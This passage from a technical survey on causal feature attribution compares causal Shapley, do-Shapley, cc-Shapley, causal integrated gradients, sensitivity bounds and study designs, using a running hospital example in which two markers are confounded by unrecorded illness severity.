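| Obesity causes apnea | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x$ |
| Each affects the other | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x$ |

If obesity and apnea are linked only by a shared genetic cause, making someone obese would not change their apnea, so the causal value for obesity is zero. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give another example of the same fault in conditional values. In a model of salaries, learning an employee's education changes their expected age, although giving someone a degree doesn't change their age.

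Few analysts could draw a complete graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask them only to sort the features into groups in causal order and say whether each group's members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The software uses a group's known features to fill in its unknown ones if the features affect one another, but not if they share a hidden cause.

Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days, one in October and one in December, that both had a temperature of about 13°C and had similar predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, so the explanations for the two days differed. This seems reasonable because 13°C is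 cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues did not test whether such explanations serve users better, and called for studies of this.

### Why the correct graph does not help the hospital

Suppose the hospital's analyst correctly tells the software that the two markers share a hidden cause and that neither affects the other. For the patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, setting only $A$ to 2 leaves $B$ at its average of zero, so the model $f=A+B$ predicts two extra days. Setting only $B$ to 1 gives one extra day, and setting both gives three. The causal Shapley values are therefore 2 for $A$ and 1 for $B$, the same as the marginal ones.

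The graph also shows that neither marker affects the stay, but the calculation does not use this fact. It works out how intervening on one feature changes the other, then applies the model to the result, and the model's weights already include the effect of severity. When $A$ is a protective substance, the causal Shapley values are both +1, although the substance shortened this patient's stay by a day.

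A better graph can't fix this as long as the attributions must add up to the model's prediction. A method that satisfies completeness must divide the original hospital's three predicted extra days among the markers, even though the markers cause none of those days. Knowing how the features affect one another can only change how those days are divided.

### Do-Shapley values

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replaced the model's prediction with the outcome:

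$$v_{\text{do}}(S)=E\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley formula then works as before. In the original hospital, setting either marker or both leaves the average stay at $c$, so every difference in the formula is zero and both markers get an attribution of zero. Here are the results for the same patient in all three versions of the hospital.

| Hospital | Causal Shapley: $A$, $B$, total | Do-Shapley: $A$, $B$, total |
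|---|---|---|
| Neither marker affects the stay | 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| $A$ shortens the stay by half a day per unit | 1, 1, 2 | −1, 0, −1 |
| Each marker lengthens the stay by a day per unit, and severity has no effect | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

Do-Shapley values give the doctor the right answer in every row, but they no longer sum to the model's prediction. Their total is $E[Y\mid do(x)]-E[Y]$, which in the first two rows is three days less than the prediction. That difference is the omitted-variable bias. Do-Shapley values therefore don't help a user who wants to know why the model predicted a long stay.

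The total also differs from the individual patient's actual stay, because do-Shapley values describe averages. Parafita and colleagues prove that this difference can be attributed to noise in the outcome, treated as an additional player in the game, if the noise is additive and no hidden cause affects both the outcome and a feature. The hospital example does not meet the second condition.

Jung and colleagues justify do-Shapley values as the only attributions that meet four requirements. The values must add up to the difference between $E[Y\mid do(x)]$ and the average outcome, a feature with no causal effect must get zero, features with equal causal effects must get equal credit, and the credits of any group of features must approximate the effect of setting that group.

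Replacing $Y$ with a model's prediction $f(X)$ inside the expectation of the do-Shapley formula gives causal Shapley values. For a confounded model, this change matters a great deal, as the table shows. The names can confuse readers, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) treats "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" as two names for one quantity.

### Identifiability

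The table was easy to fill in because we know its equations, but a real hospital has only its records and perhaps a graph. A causal quantity is identifiable if we can compute it from the graph and the full distribution of the recorded variables, without knowing the equations. Do-Shapley values are identifiable if $E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$ is identifiable for every set $S$ of features.

They are not identifiable in a graph with these arrows:

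$$U\to A,\qquad U\to B,\qquad U\to Y,\qquad A\to Y,\qquad B\to Y,$$

where $U$ is unrecorded. This is the graph that a cautious analyst would draw for the hospital, since it allows each marker to have an effect of its own. It is compatible with both matched hospitals if an arrow may stand for an effect of any size, including zero. Their records have the same distribution, yet the do-Shapley values are 0 and 0 in one and 2 and 1 in the other. No calculation from the records could return both answers.

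An analyst who drew the graph without the arrows from the markers to the stay would get the correct zeros, because Parafita and colleagues prove that any feature with no directed path to the outcome has a do-Shapley value of zero. But those zeros would follow from the analyst's assumption about the graph, not from the records.

Jung and colleagues show that identifiability is guaranteed if no chain of hidden common causes links a feature to one of its direct effects. The cautious graph fails this condition because severity links marker $A$ to the stay, which is a direct effect of $A$.

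A feature's effect can sometimes be estimated even when a hidden cause affects both the feature and the outcome. Suppose marker $A$ affects the stay only by damaging the kidneys, the hospital measures the damage, and severity affects the kidneys only through $A$. If the relations are linear, two regressions recover the effect of $A$. Regressing kidney damage on $A$ gives the effect of $A$ on the kidneys, because nothing confounds that relation. Regressing the stay on kidney damage with $A$ held fixed gives the effect of the damage, because holding $A$ fixed blocks the route through severity. Multiplying these two effects gives the effect of $A$ on the stay. This graph meets the condition, since severity confounds the relation between $A$ and the stay, but not the one between $A$ and the kidneys.

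Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any combination. This reduces the number of checks for $n$ features from $2^n$ to $n$. In the cautious graph, the check would fail at marker $A$ before any training was done.

This check matters because software can produce numbers even when the check fails. Jung and colleagues derived a separate formula for each set of features, which becomes impractical for large graphs. Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model that follows the analyst's graph and imitates the data, then simulate interventions in it. Any such model that reproduces the data distribution gives the right answer for identifiable quantities, but for other quantities the answer depends on which of many equally good models the training finds. A model trained on the first hospital's records with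 the cautious graph could reproduce those records perfectly and still simulate the second hospital. Parafita and colleagues say the calculation should stop if it reaches a quantity that is not identifiable.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was. If $A$ affects the outcome only through $B$, setting both has the same effect as setting $B$ alone, so the software needs to evaluate only one of the two sets. Parafita and colleagues used this shortcut to explain one case with 100 features in about 21 minutes, compared with 26 minutes without the shortcut or stored results. Witter and colleagues compute exact values in time proportional to the number of sets with different effects, which ranges from about $n$ to $2^n$ for $n$ features, depending on the graph.

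The experiments support the method where its assumptions hold. Jung and colleagues simulated outcomes from three features under three graphs. Their best estimator, which uses double machine learning, ranked the features with a rank correlation of 0.8 to 1.0 with the true ranking, compared with −0.74 to 0.52 for conditional values. Parafita and colleagues also got good estimates when two features had a hidden common cause. But neither experiment included a hidden cause that made the values unidentifiable.

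Even Jung and colleagues' motivating example leaves out unobserved confounding. They use the subscription company from SHAP's documentation, but in their version the company has recorded how much each customer needs the product. In the original simulation, that variable was unobserved and distorted the attributions.

### Causal integrated gradients

Shapley methods become slow with thousands of features, such as the genes in a cell. Michiels and colleagues therefore added a causal graph to integrated gradients. Their method has three steps:

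1. For each feature that has recorded causes, train a helper model $s_j$ to predict it from them.
2. Move along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and split the change in each feature into a part that its causes predict and a remainder.
3. Credit the remainder to the feature itself and the predicted part to its causes.

The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$R_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dr_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha+\sum_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

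where $r_i$ is the remainder for feature $i$ and the sum runs over the features that $i$ directly affects. The first term is the direct effect and the second the indirect one.

Suppose a model returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, but each one-unit increase in $x_1$ raises $x_2$ by half a unit. For the input $(2,3)$ and a baseline of zero, $x_1$ accounts for one unit of $x_2$, so the method of Michiels and colleagues gives 1 to $x_1$ and the remaining 2 to $x_2$. Ordinary integrated gradients would give 0 and 3. Causal Shapley values, with both averages at zero, would give 0.5 and 2.5, because they split an indirect effect between the two features. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates credit on the earliest causes and may undervalue intermediate features.

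The graph must have directed arrows and no cycles, and it cannot mark a hidden common cause. Michiels and colleagues say that the effect of an unmodeled confounder goes into the remainder and counts as part of the feature's direct effect. If the hospital's analyst draws no arrow between the markers, the method reduces to ordinary integrated gradients and gives attributions of 2 and 1. An analyst who mistook the correlation for an effect of $A$ on $B$ would get 3 and 0, and one who drew the arrow the other way would get 1.5 and 1.5. All three pairs sum to the same confounded total.

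The method did well in three experiments. On simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features, Michiels and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the features with the effects of intervening on them. For features without causes of their own, causal integrated gradients matched the true ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values came close but took far longer to compute, and conditional values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. However, the true ranking was based on effects on the model's prediction, so the scores would not have dropped if the model had picked up the effect of a missing cause.

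The second experiment used simulated cells in which a known set of regulating genes drives the cell's development. Causal integrated gradients ranked these genes near the top, with a score of about 98 on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. Michiels and colleagues then damaged the part of the graph that connects these genes:

| Change to the arrows | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
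| False arrows added | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| True arrows removed | 93 | 90 | 70 |
| True arrows reversed | 79 | 62 | 51 |

False arrows did little harm because the helper models learned to give them almost no weight. This may not hold for a false arrow between two features with a hidden common cause, such as the hospital's markers, because those features really are correlated and the helper model can learn that correlation.

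In the third experiment, on real immune cells, a network predicted whether a cell had received interferon, a protein that triggers antiviral defenses. Causal integrated gradients ranked the regulating genes that respond to interferon higher than ordinary integrated gradients or a SHAP variant did. The other two methods were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these cells, so both the method and the test used approximate graphs.

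### cc-Shapley and collider bias

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley (short for causal context Shapley) to remove collider bias. It observes the feature whose importance is in question but intervenes on the other features. The contribution of feature $i$ in the context of a set $S$ is

$$E\bigl[Y\mid X_i=x_i,\,do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]-E\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr],$$

and the usual Shapley weights average this over all sets $S$. Intervening on a collider removes the arrows into it, so it can't create an association between its causes.

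In the breakfast example, ordinary Shapley values count a large meal as evidence against diabetes because it explains a high glucose reading. With cc-Shapley, the meal gets zero importance, and the information about it contributes to the importance of the glucose reading instead. Under Martin and Haufe's equations, a patient with a reading of 120 has about a 99% chance of diabetes if they have eaten no carbohydrates, and about a 0.5% chance after an average breakfast.

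Do-Shapley values would give zero to both the meal and the glucose reading here, since neither causes diabetes. Those zeros are correct for someone looking for a treatment but don't help someone making a diagnosis. With causal Shapley values, the meal still counts as evidence against diabetes, because these values explain a model that subtracts it.

The hospital's drug trial had the same problem, since the trained model, $f=1.5A+1.5D$, makes a harmless drug look harmful. If the analyst draws the arrow from the dose to the marker, the methods give these results:

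| Method | Extra days credited to each unit of the drug |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 1.5 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.75 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 |
| Do-Shapley | 0 |

A graph of the features can thus correct an error. Causal integrated gradients gives the drug zero attribution because its direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effect through the marker cancel. Causal Shapley values average over both orders in which the features can be added, only one of which includes the indirect effect. But all of these methods except do-Shapley still attribute the effect of severity to marker $A$.

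cc-Shapley does this by design. Martin and Haufe want a feature to count if it is informative about the outcome, even when it has no effect on it, as in diagnosis. For the two-marker patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, cc-Shapley values are 3 and 1.5, the average extra stays of patients with each reading. They add up to 4.5 days, more than the model's prediction, because cc-Shapley gives up completeness. Martin and Haufe also assume that no confounder is missing from the graph, so an analyst without a record of severity could not count on their procedure for estimating the values.

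Tests of a single step of the calculation used 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. When a second feature acted almost purely as a collider, conditioning on it often changed the first feature's coefficient substantially, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. On real measurements of proteins in cells, cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the simple associations than ordinary Shapley values did, but there is no independent record of which attributions are right for these data. The method is also slow because it needs two fitted models for every feature and every context.

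### Causal orderings and learned graphs

Asymmetric Shapley values instead average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, and fill in unknown features as conditional values do. They would also give the randomised drug zero credit. But as Heskes and colleagues point out, they still credit obesity when a hidden gene links it to apnea. They can also change abruptly with the declared order. If a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is yes, each feature gets a credit of 1/4 for a prediction of 1. Declaring that the first feature comes before the second, even though it has no effect on the second, changes the credits to 0 and 1/2.

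When no causal graph is available, software can try to learn one from the data. Bucur (2025) describes Causal SHAP, which reweights Shapley values by estimated causal strengths. It estimates these strengths with IDA, which assumes no hidden common causes, so an unobserved confounder would bias the weights too.

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) drops that assumption. Its method learns a graph that connects interpretable features with the model's output and allows hidden common causes among them. The graph can show which features influence the prediction and which are only associated with it. In the hospital example, the correct graph would have an arrow from each marker to the prediction, which describes the model accurately but does not help the doctor.

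Learning a causal graph of the stay itself would also not show whether the markers affect it. If chance also affects the stay, any two of the three variables (the two markers and the stay) remain associated when the analyst holds the third fixed. A method that allows hidden causes would then have to leave open whether each marker affects the stay, shares a hidden cause with it, or both, because the records are consistent with all three possibilities.

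| Method | What it explains | What it needs | Does it remove bias from a missing cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley | The prediction | A causal order of the features, and the reason for correlations within each group | No |
| Asymmetric Shapley | The prediction | A causal order of the features | No |
| Causal SHAP | The prediction | Causal strengths estimated from data | No |
| Causal integrated gradients | The prediction | A graph of the features without hidden causes, and a model with gradients | No |
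| Learned graphs with hidden causes | The prediction | Interpretable features and many predictions | No |
| cc-Shapley | The outcome's association with each feature | A full graph without hidden causes | No, but it removes collider bias |
| Do-Shapley | The outcome under intervention | A full graph in which the effects are identifiable | Yes, if the graph is correct |

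## Bounding the bias and measuring the causal effect by other means

When a causal effect is not identifiable from the available data, no attribution method can recover it from those data. An analyst can still calculate how strong an unobserved confounder would have to be to account for a result, or collect data that do identify the effect.

### How strong a missing cause would have to be

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst supposes that a cause is missing and works out how much bias it could create. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, extended the omitted-variable formula for this purpose. Their approach describes the missing cause by two shares. $R_A^2$ is the share it explains of the variation in feature $A$ that the other recorded features leave unexplained. $R_Y^2$ is the share it explains of the variation in the outcome that all the recorded features leave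 unexplained. In a linear model, the weight of $A$ then differs from its causal coefficient by at most

$$\sqrt{R_Y^2\cdot\frac{R_A^2}{1-R_A^2}}\;\times\;\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_A},$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of the unexplained parts of the feature and the outcome. The analyst can calculate both of these from the records, but has to assume the two shares.

In the hospital we know the shares, so we can check the bound. Marker $B$ leaves a variance of 1.5 in marker $A$, of which severity accounts for 0.5, so $R_A^2=1/3$. The two markers together leave a variance of 3 in the stay, and severity explains all of it, so $R_Y^2=1$. The bound is

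$$\sqrt{1\times\frac{1/3}{2/3}}\times\sqrt{\frac{3}{1.5}}=\sqrt{\tfrac12}\times\sqrt2=1,$$

which is exactly the bias in the weight of $A$. In general the bias can be smaller than the bound, but here a single missing cause acts linearly on both the marker and the stay.

The hospital's analyst doesn't know the shares and would have to try several values. This table gives the largest possible bias for each combination of values, which the analyst can compare with the fitted weight of 1.

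| Share of the stay explained | 10% of $A$ explained | 33% of $A$ | 50% of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.47 | 1 | 1.41 |

Cinelli and Hazlett proposed summarising such a table by a robustness value. If a missing cause explained the same share of the variation in the feature and in the outcome, the robustness value is the smallest share that could overturn the result. For marker $A$ it is 50%, ignoring sampling error, even though the marker's weight is entirely due to severity. Someone who knows the subject must therefore judge whether such a cause is likely. Here a doctor would probably think so, because illness largely determines how long people stay in hospital.

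For a linear model, a bound on the bias in a weight also bounds the bias in the attribution. The marginal Shapley value of $A$ is 2 days for a patient with $A=2$. If the analyst allows for a bias of up to 1 in the weight, in either direction, the causal contribution could be anywhere from 0 to 4 days.

The records cannot narrow this range. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that when the unexplained parts are normally distributed with constant variance, every combination of shares below 100% has some missing cause that would produce it and still fit the records. The second matched hospital has the same records and no bias.

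### The general bound

For models that are not linear, Chernozhukov and colleagues derive a bound of the same form:

$$|\theta-\theta_s|\le|\rho|\;C_Y\,C_D\,S .$$

Here $\theta$ is the effect the analyst would find with the missing cause included, and $\theta_s$ is the effect found without it. $C_Y^2$ is again a share of the unexplained variation in the outcome. $C_D^2$ measures how much the missing cause would change the weights that turn outcomes into an estimate of the effect. For a yes-or-no treatment, it is the proportional gain in average precision from using the missing cause to help predict who gets the treatment. The correlation between the errors in the predicted outcome and in the weights is $\rho$, which lies between −1 and 1. The analyst can estimate $S$ from the records and can set $\rho$ to 1 to be safe.

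The bound covers effects that are linear in the average outcome given the features. These include:

- the average difference a treatment makes, for everyone, for a chosen group, or for those who did or did not receive it
- the average slope of the outcome in a continuous feature
- the average effect of shifting the recorded features by a rule, or of changing their distribution.

Donnelly and colleagues point out that common importance measures such as SHAP are not in this class because they are quadratic. A Shapley value for one case is linear in the model, but importance scores usually square the values or take their absolute values before averaging. A company could therefore use the bound to study the average effect of discounts on renewals, but not to correct a SHAP ranking.

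Chernozhukov and colleagues applied it to American retirement accounts. In data from 1991, people whose employers offered a 401(k) savings plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than other people. Adjusting for income, age and other recorded characteristics reduced the difference to about $9,000. Employers that offer a plan may also differ in unrecorded ways, such as how generously they match their workers' contributions.

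The robustness value was 5.4%, after allowing for sampling error. To see whether a missing cause might be that strong, the researchers estimated how much variation in assets the employers' contributions could plausibly explain. They settled on 4% of the unexplained variation in assets and 3% of the unexplained variation in eligibility. With those values, the bias would be at most about $4,200, and the effect would remain positive. They also found, by comparison with recorded causes, that a missing cause as strong as income could overturn the result, but one a quarter as strong could not.

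That comparison helps only if there is reason to think the missing cause is weaker than the recorded ones. An economist can argue that people choose jobs mainly for the salary, but the hospital's analyst has no such argument because the recorded markers are noisy readings of the missing cause.

### UNIVERSE: bounds on a feature's importance

Donnelly and colleagues' method, UNIVERSE, bounds the importance a feature would have in the best possible predictor with access to the missing variables. In their experiments, they measure importance by model reliance, which is how much a model's error rises when each person's value of the feature is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person.

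If the missing variables have some fixed value $u$, the best predictor depends only on the recorded features. Call this function the sub-model $f_u$. Nobody knows the sub-models, but UNIVERSE finds a set of models that should contain them all:

1. The analyst assumes a loss limit, which is the largest average error that any sub-model would make if applied to everyone, including people with other values of $u$.
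2. The software finds all models of a chosen type whose error is below the limit. This is the Rashomon set. It raises the limit slightly, to allow for chance differences between the sample and the population and for any penalty on complicated models.
3. It computes the feature's importance in every model in the set and takes the lowest and highest values.
4. It widens this range by $\alpha$, for sampling error in the importance scores, and by $\tau_j$, a drift allowance that the analyst also assumes. The allowance is needed because a sub-model's importance scores can differ between the people it describes and everyone else.

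For feature $j$, with $\Phi_j(f)$ as its importance in model $f$ and $\mathcal R$ as the Rashomon set, the interval is

$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in\mathcal R}\Phi_j(f)-\tau_j-\alpha,\;\; \max_{f\in\mathcal R}\Phi_j(f)+\tau_j+\alpha\Bigr].$$

An example from the paper's appendix shows why a single model is not enough. Three recorded features and one missing variable are independent coin flips. When the missing variable is 0, the outcome is 1 if the first two features differ. When the missing variable is 1, the outcome is 1 if the first and third differ. Without the missing variable, the best possible accuracy is 75%, and a model can reach it using only the first and second features, or only the first and third, even though the outcome depends on all three.

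The second feature's importance in the complete predictor is 25 percentage points of error. Both sub-models are wrong for 25% of people, so the loss limit is 25%, and the feature's importance in the Rashomon set ranges from 0 to 25 points. This range includes the right answer, but the drift allowance in this example is 50 points, so the full interval runs from −50 to 75 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

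To test the method, Donnelly and colleagues took the features of four real datasets, covering 6,907 criminal defendants, 4,424 students, 10,459 credit applicants and 6,497 wines. They divided each dataset in two, fitted a small decision tree to each half, using different features for each, and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. They then hid which half each case came from, making this the missing variable. In repeated samples of 100 to 500,000 cases, the intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target. Without the allowances, the rate could fall well below 80%.

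The researchers gave the method the true loss limit and drift, which no analyst would have. The tests therefore confirm that the intervals work when the assumptions are right, but they don't show whether analysts can choose those assumptions well.

Donnelly and colleagues also used the FICO credit data as a case study with real outcomes. The most predictive feature is the external risk estimate, a score that banks often pay for. The best decision tree was right for 71% of applicants. The loss limit had to rise enough to admit models with 68% accuracy before the Rashomon set included one that did not need the score, even with no drift allowance. So if some missing variable had sub-models that were right for only 68% of applicants, the score might be unnecessary once a lender recorded that variable.

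They conclude that other features "could easily replace" the score, but the calculation shows only that the data do not rule out a replacement. Finding one would require collecting the missing information, such as income, and training a model on it.

The same logic gives very wide bounds for the hospital. With severity fixed at $u$, the best prediction is the constant $c+3u$, and any constant prediction for all patients has a mean squared error of at least 9. Among linear models with an error of up to 9, the weight of $A$ ranges from −1 to 3. This range includes the true value of zero, but also almost every other value a doctor might have believed.

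Even a narrow interval would not bound a causal effect, because the best predictor can use features that don't affect the outcome, such as the by-product of the outcome in Vowels's simulation. Donnelly and colleagues write that SHAP and averaged integrated gradients also fit their framework, but did not test either.

### ConfoundingSHAP: dividing up the measured confounding

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use the Shapley formula for a different purpose. They do not explain a prediction. They start with a treatment, compare treated and untreated people, and work out how much each recorded variable contributes to the confounding in that comparison. The value function is

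$$v(S)=\tau-\delta_S,$$

where $\tau$ is the average treatment effect after adjusting for every recorded variable and $\delta_S$ is the average difference between treated and untreated people after adjusting only for those in $S$. The Shapley values therefore add up to the gap between the raw difference and the fully adjusted effect.

shapiq's *Confounding SHAP*, a worked example in the documentation of a software package for Shapley values, applies this to 200 simulated cases. The raw difference is 1.287 and the adjusted effect is 0.487, leaving a gap of 0.80.

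| Variable | Role in the simulation | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Affects treatment and outcome | 1.11 |
| Instrument | Affects only treatment | 0.11 |
| Outcome-only variable | Affects only the outcome | −0.21 |
| Effect modifier | Changes the size of the treatment effect | −0.21 |

The confounder correctly gets by far the largest share of the gap. But Brockschmidt and colleagues' equations for this kind of dataset imply a true average effect of about 1, so the adjusted estimate of 0.487 is far too low, and much of the gap is estimation error.

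With larger samples, the method did well. In simulations with 17 variables, the five confounders ranked highest in repeated runs. In data from an HIV trial, the values were close to zero under the original random assignment and large for the right variables after the researchers introduced confounding. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, the method identified a severity-of-illness score, a plausible confounder because sicker patients are more likely both to get a catheter and to die.

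The method cannot detect a cause that nobody recorded, because it treats the fully adjusted effect as correct. In the hospital example, a regression of the stay on $A$ alone gives a weight of 1.5, and adding $B$ lowers it to 1. From these slopes, the method would assign a confounding contribution of 0.5 to $B$ and take the remaining 1 as the true effect of $A$, although all of that remainder comes from severity. Brockschmidt and colleagues state this assumption and describe sensitivity analysis as a complement to their method.

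### Study designs that allow for a hidden cause

Some study designs can measure a causal effect even when a common cause is unrecorded, but each needs something beyond an ordinary table of past cases.

| Design | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Control over who gets the treatment | The average effect of that treatment on people like the participants |
| Instrumental variable | Something that shifts the feature, affects the outcome only through it, and shares no unrecorded cause with the outcome | The effect of the feature, usually only for those whose feature it shifts |
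| Regression discontinuity | A rule that assigns treatment at a cutoff which nobody can precisely manipulate | The effect of the treatment on people near the cutoff |
| Proxy-based methods | Two suitable proxies of the hidden cause, with independent errors | The effect of the feature, if the assumptions about the proxies hold |

**Randomised experiments.** The hospital could give a drug that lowers $A$ by one unit to a random half of its patients. If the drug does nothing else, stays would not change in the original hospital and would fall by a day in the second matched hospital. With 200 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference would be 0.3 days, small enough to distinguish the two hospitals, which is impossible from their ordinary records. If the drug had other effects, the trial would still show whether it shortens stays, but not whether it does so by lowering $A$.

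**Instrumental variables.** Suppose the hospital uses two infusion fluids, depending on which is in stock, and one of them raises $A$ by half a unit. The effect of $A$ is the difference in average stay between the two groups of patients, divided by the difference in their average $A$. This gives $0/0.5=0$ in the original hospital and $0.5/0.5=1$ in the second. If the fluid that raises $A$ also shortened stays by 0.2 days in some other way, the estimate would be too low by $0.2/0.5=0.4$. The less the instrument (here, the choice of fluid) changes $A$, the larger the error from any such flaw. Cinelli and Hazlett's *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables* shows how to calculate how large such side effects, or confounding of the instrument itself, would have to be to change the conclusion.

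A discontinuity design compares patients just above and just below a treatment cutoff. Suppose doctors give a drug to every patient whose $A$ is 3 or higher. Patients at 2.9 and 3.1 differ in average severity by only 0.1, which corresponds to 0.3 days in hospital, and this difference shrinks as the readings compared get closer to 3. A sudden change in the length of stay at the cutoff would therefore be due to the drug. The comparison shows whether the drug helps patients with readings near 3, but not what the drug does for patients with much higher readings or whether $A$ itself affects the stay.

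**Proxy-based methods.** These use the stand-ins that caused the problem to solve it. Suppose the laboratory adds a third marker, $C=U+\varepsilon_C$, with noise like that of the other two. The analyst first predicts $B$ from $A$ and $C$, which gives $(A+C)/3$, and then regresses the stay on $A$ and this prediction. Patients with given readings of $A$ and $C$ stay $A+C$ days longer than average, and

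$$A+C=0\times A+3\times\frac{A+C}{3},$$

so the estimated effect of $A$ is zero, as it should be. If $A$ shortens the stay by half a day per unit, the left side becomes $0.5A+C$ and the estimate is −0.5, also correct.

The calculation works because $C$ affects neither the stay nor $B$, $A$ does not affect $B$, and the errors in the three markers are independent. The data do not guarantee these conditions. If $C$ lengthened the stay by a day per unit, the left side would be $A+2C$ and the estimate for $A$ would be −1, so a useless marker would look protective. An ordinary model trained on all three markers does not use these assumptions and would still give each marker a weight of 0.75.

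These designs usually examine one feature at a time, though some experiments examine several, while an attribution method can score dozens of features in seconds. It therefore makes sense to use attributions to choose which features to study, and then use one of these designs to find out whether acting on those features would help.

### What a report of attributions should state

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist for studies that report attributions. Its ten items are:

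1. the model, how it was trained, and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling for display
3. the baseline or reference data
4. the value function, or the way the method alters inputs
5. the path, or the method of sampling sets of features
6. which mathematical properties the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty
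8. whether the attributions change when the model's weights or the training labels are scrambled
9. a measure of how well the attributions match the model's behaviour, and of their stability
10. known failure modes that may apply.

Items 3 and 4 would clarify what "used SHAP" means. Readers could reproduce the Shapley values using item 3 and would know from item 4 whether they are marginal or conditional. But most of the checklist concerns the relation between the attribution and the model. Only the last item bears on confounding, and Sarpong and Commey list how attribution interacts with confounding among the open problems. In their filled-in example, a credit-risk model, the entry for known failure modes mentions the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio but no missing cause of default.

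In their table of failure modes, they recommend causal Shapley values with a causal graph for readers who mistake attributions for causal effects. But those values still include the effect of an unobserved confounder.

A study could therefore complete all ten items and still mislead a doctor. Researchers should also say whether the attributions describe the model, associations in the data or the effects of changing a feature. They should name the important causes of the outcome that are missing from the data, and say which features are likely to stand in for them. If they recommend changing a feature, they should give separate evidence of its effect, with a sensitivity analysis if that evidence comes from ordinary records.

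A few sentences would be enough for the hospital: "These values show how the model uses markers $A$ and $B$ to forecast the length of stay. We did not record severity of illness, which probably raises both markers and lengthens the stay. A missing cause that explained a third of the remaining variation in $A$ and all of the remaining variation in the stay could account for all of $A$'s weight. The forecasts are suitable for planning beds, but the values are not evidence that lowering either marker would shorten the stay."
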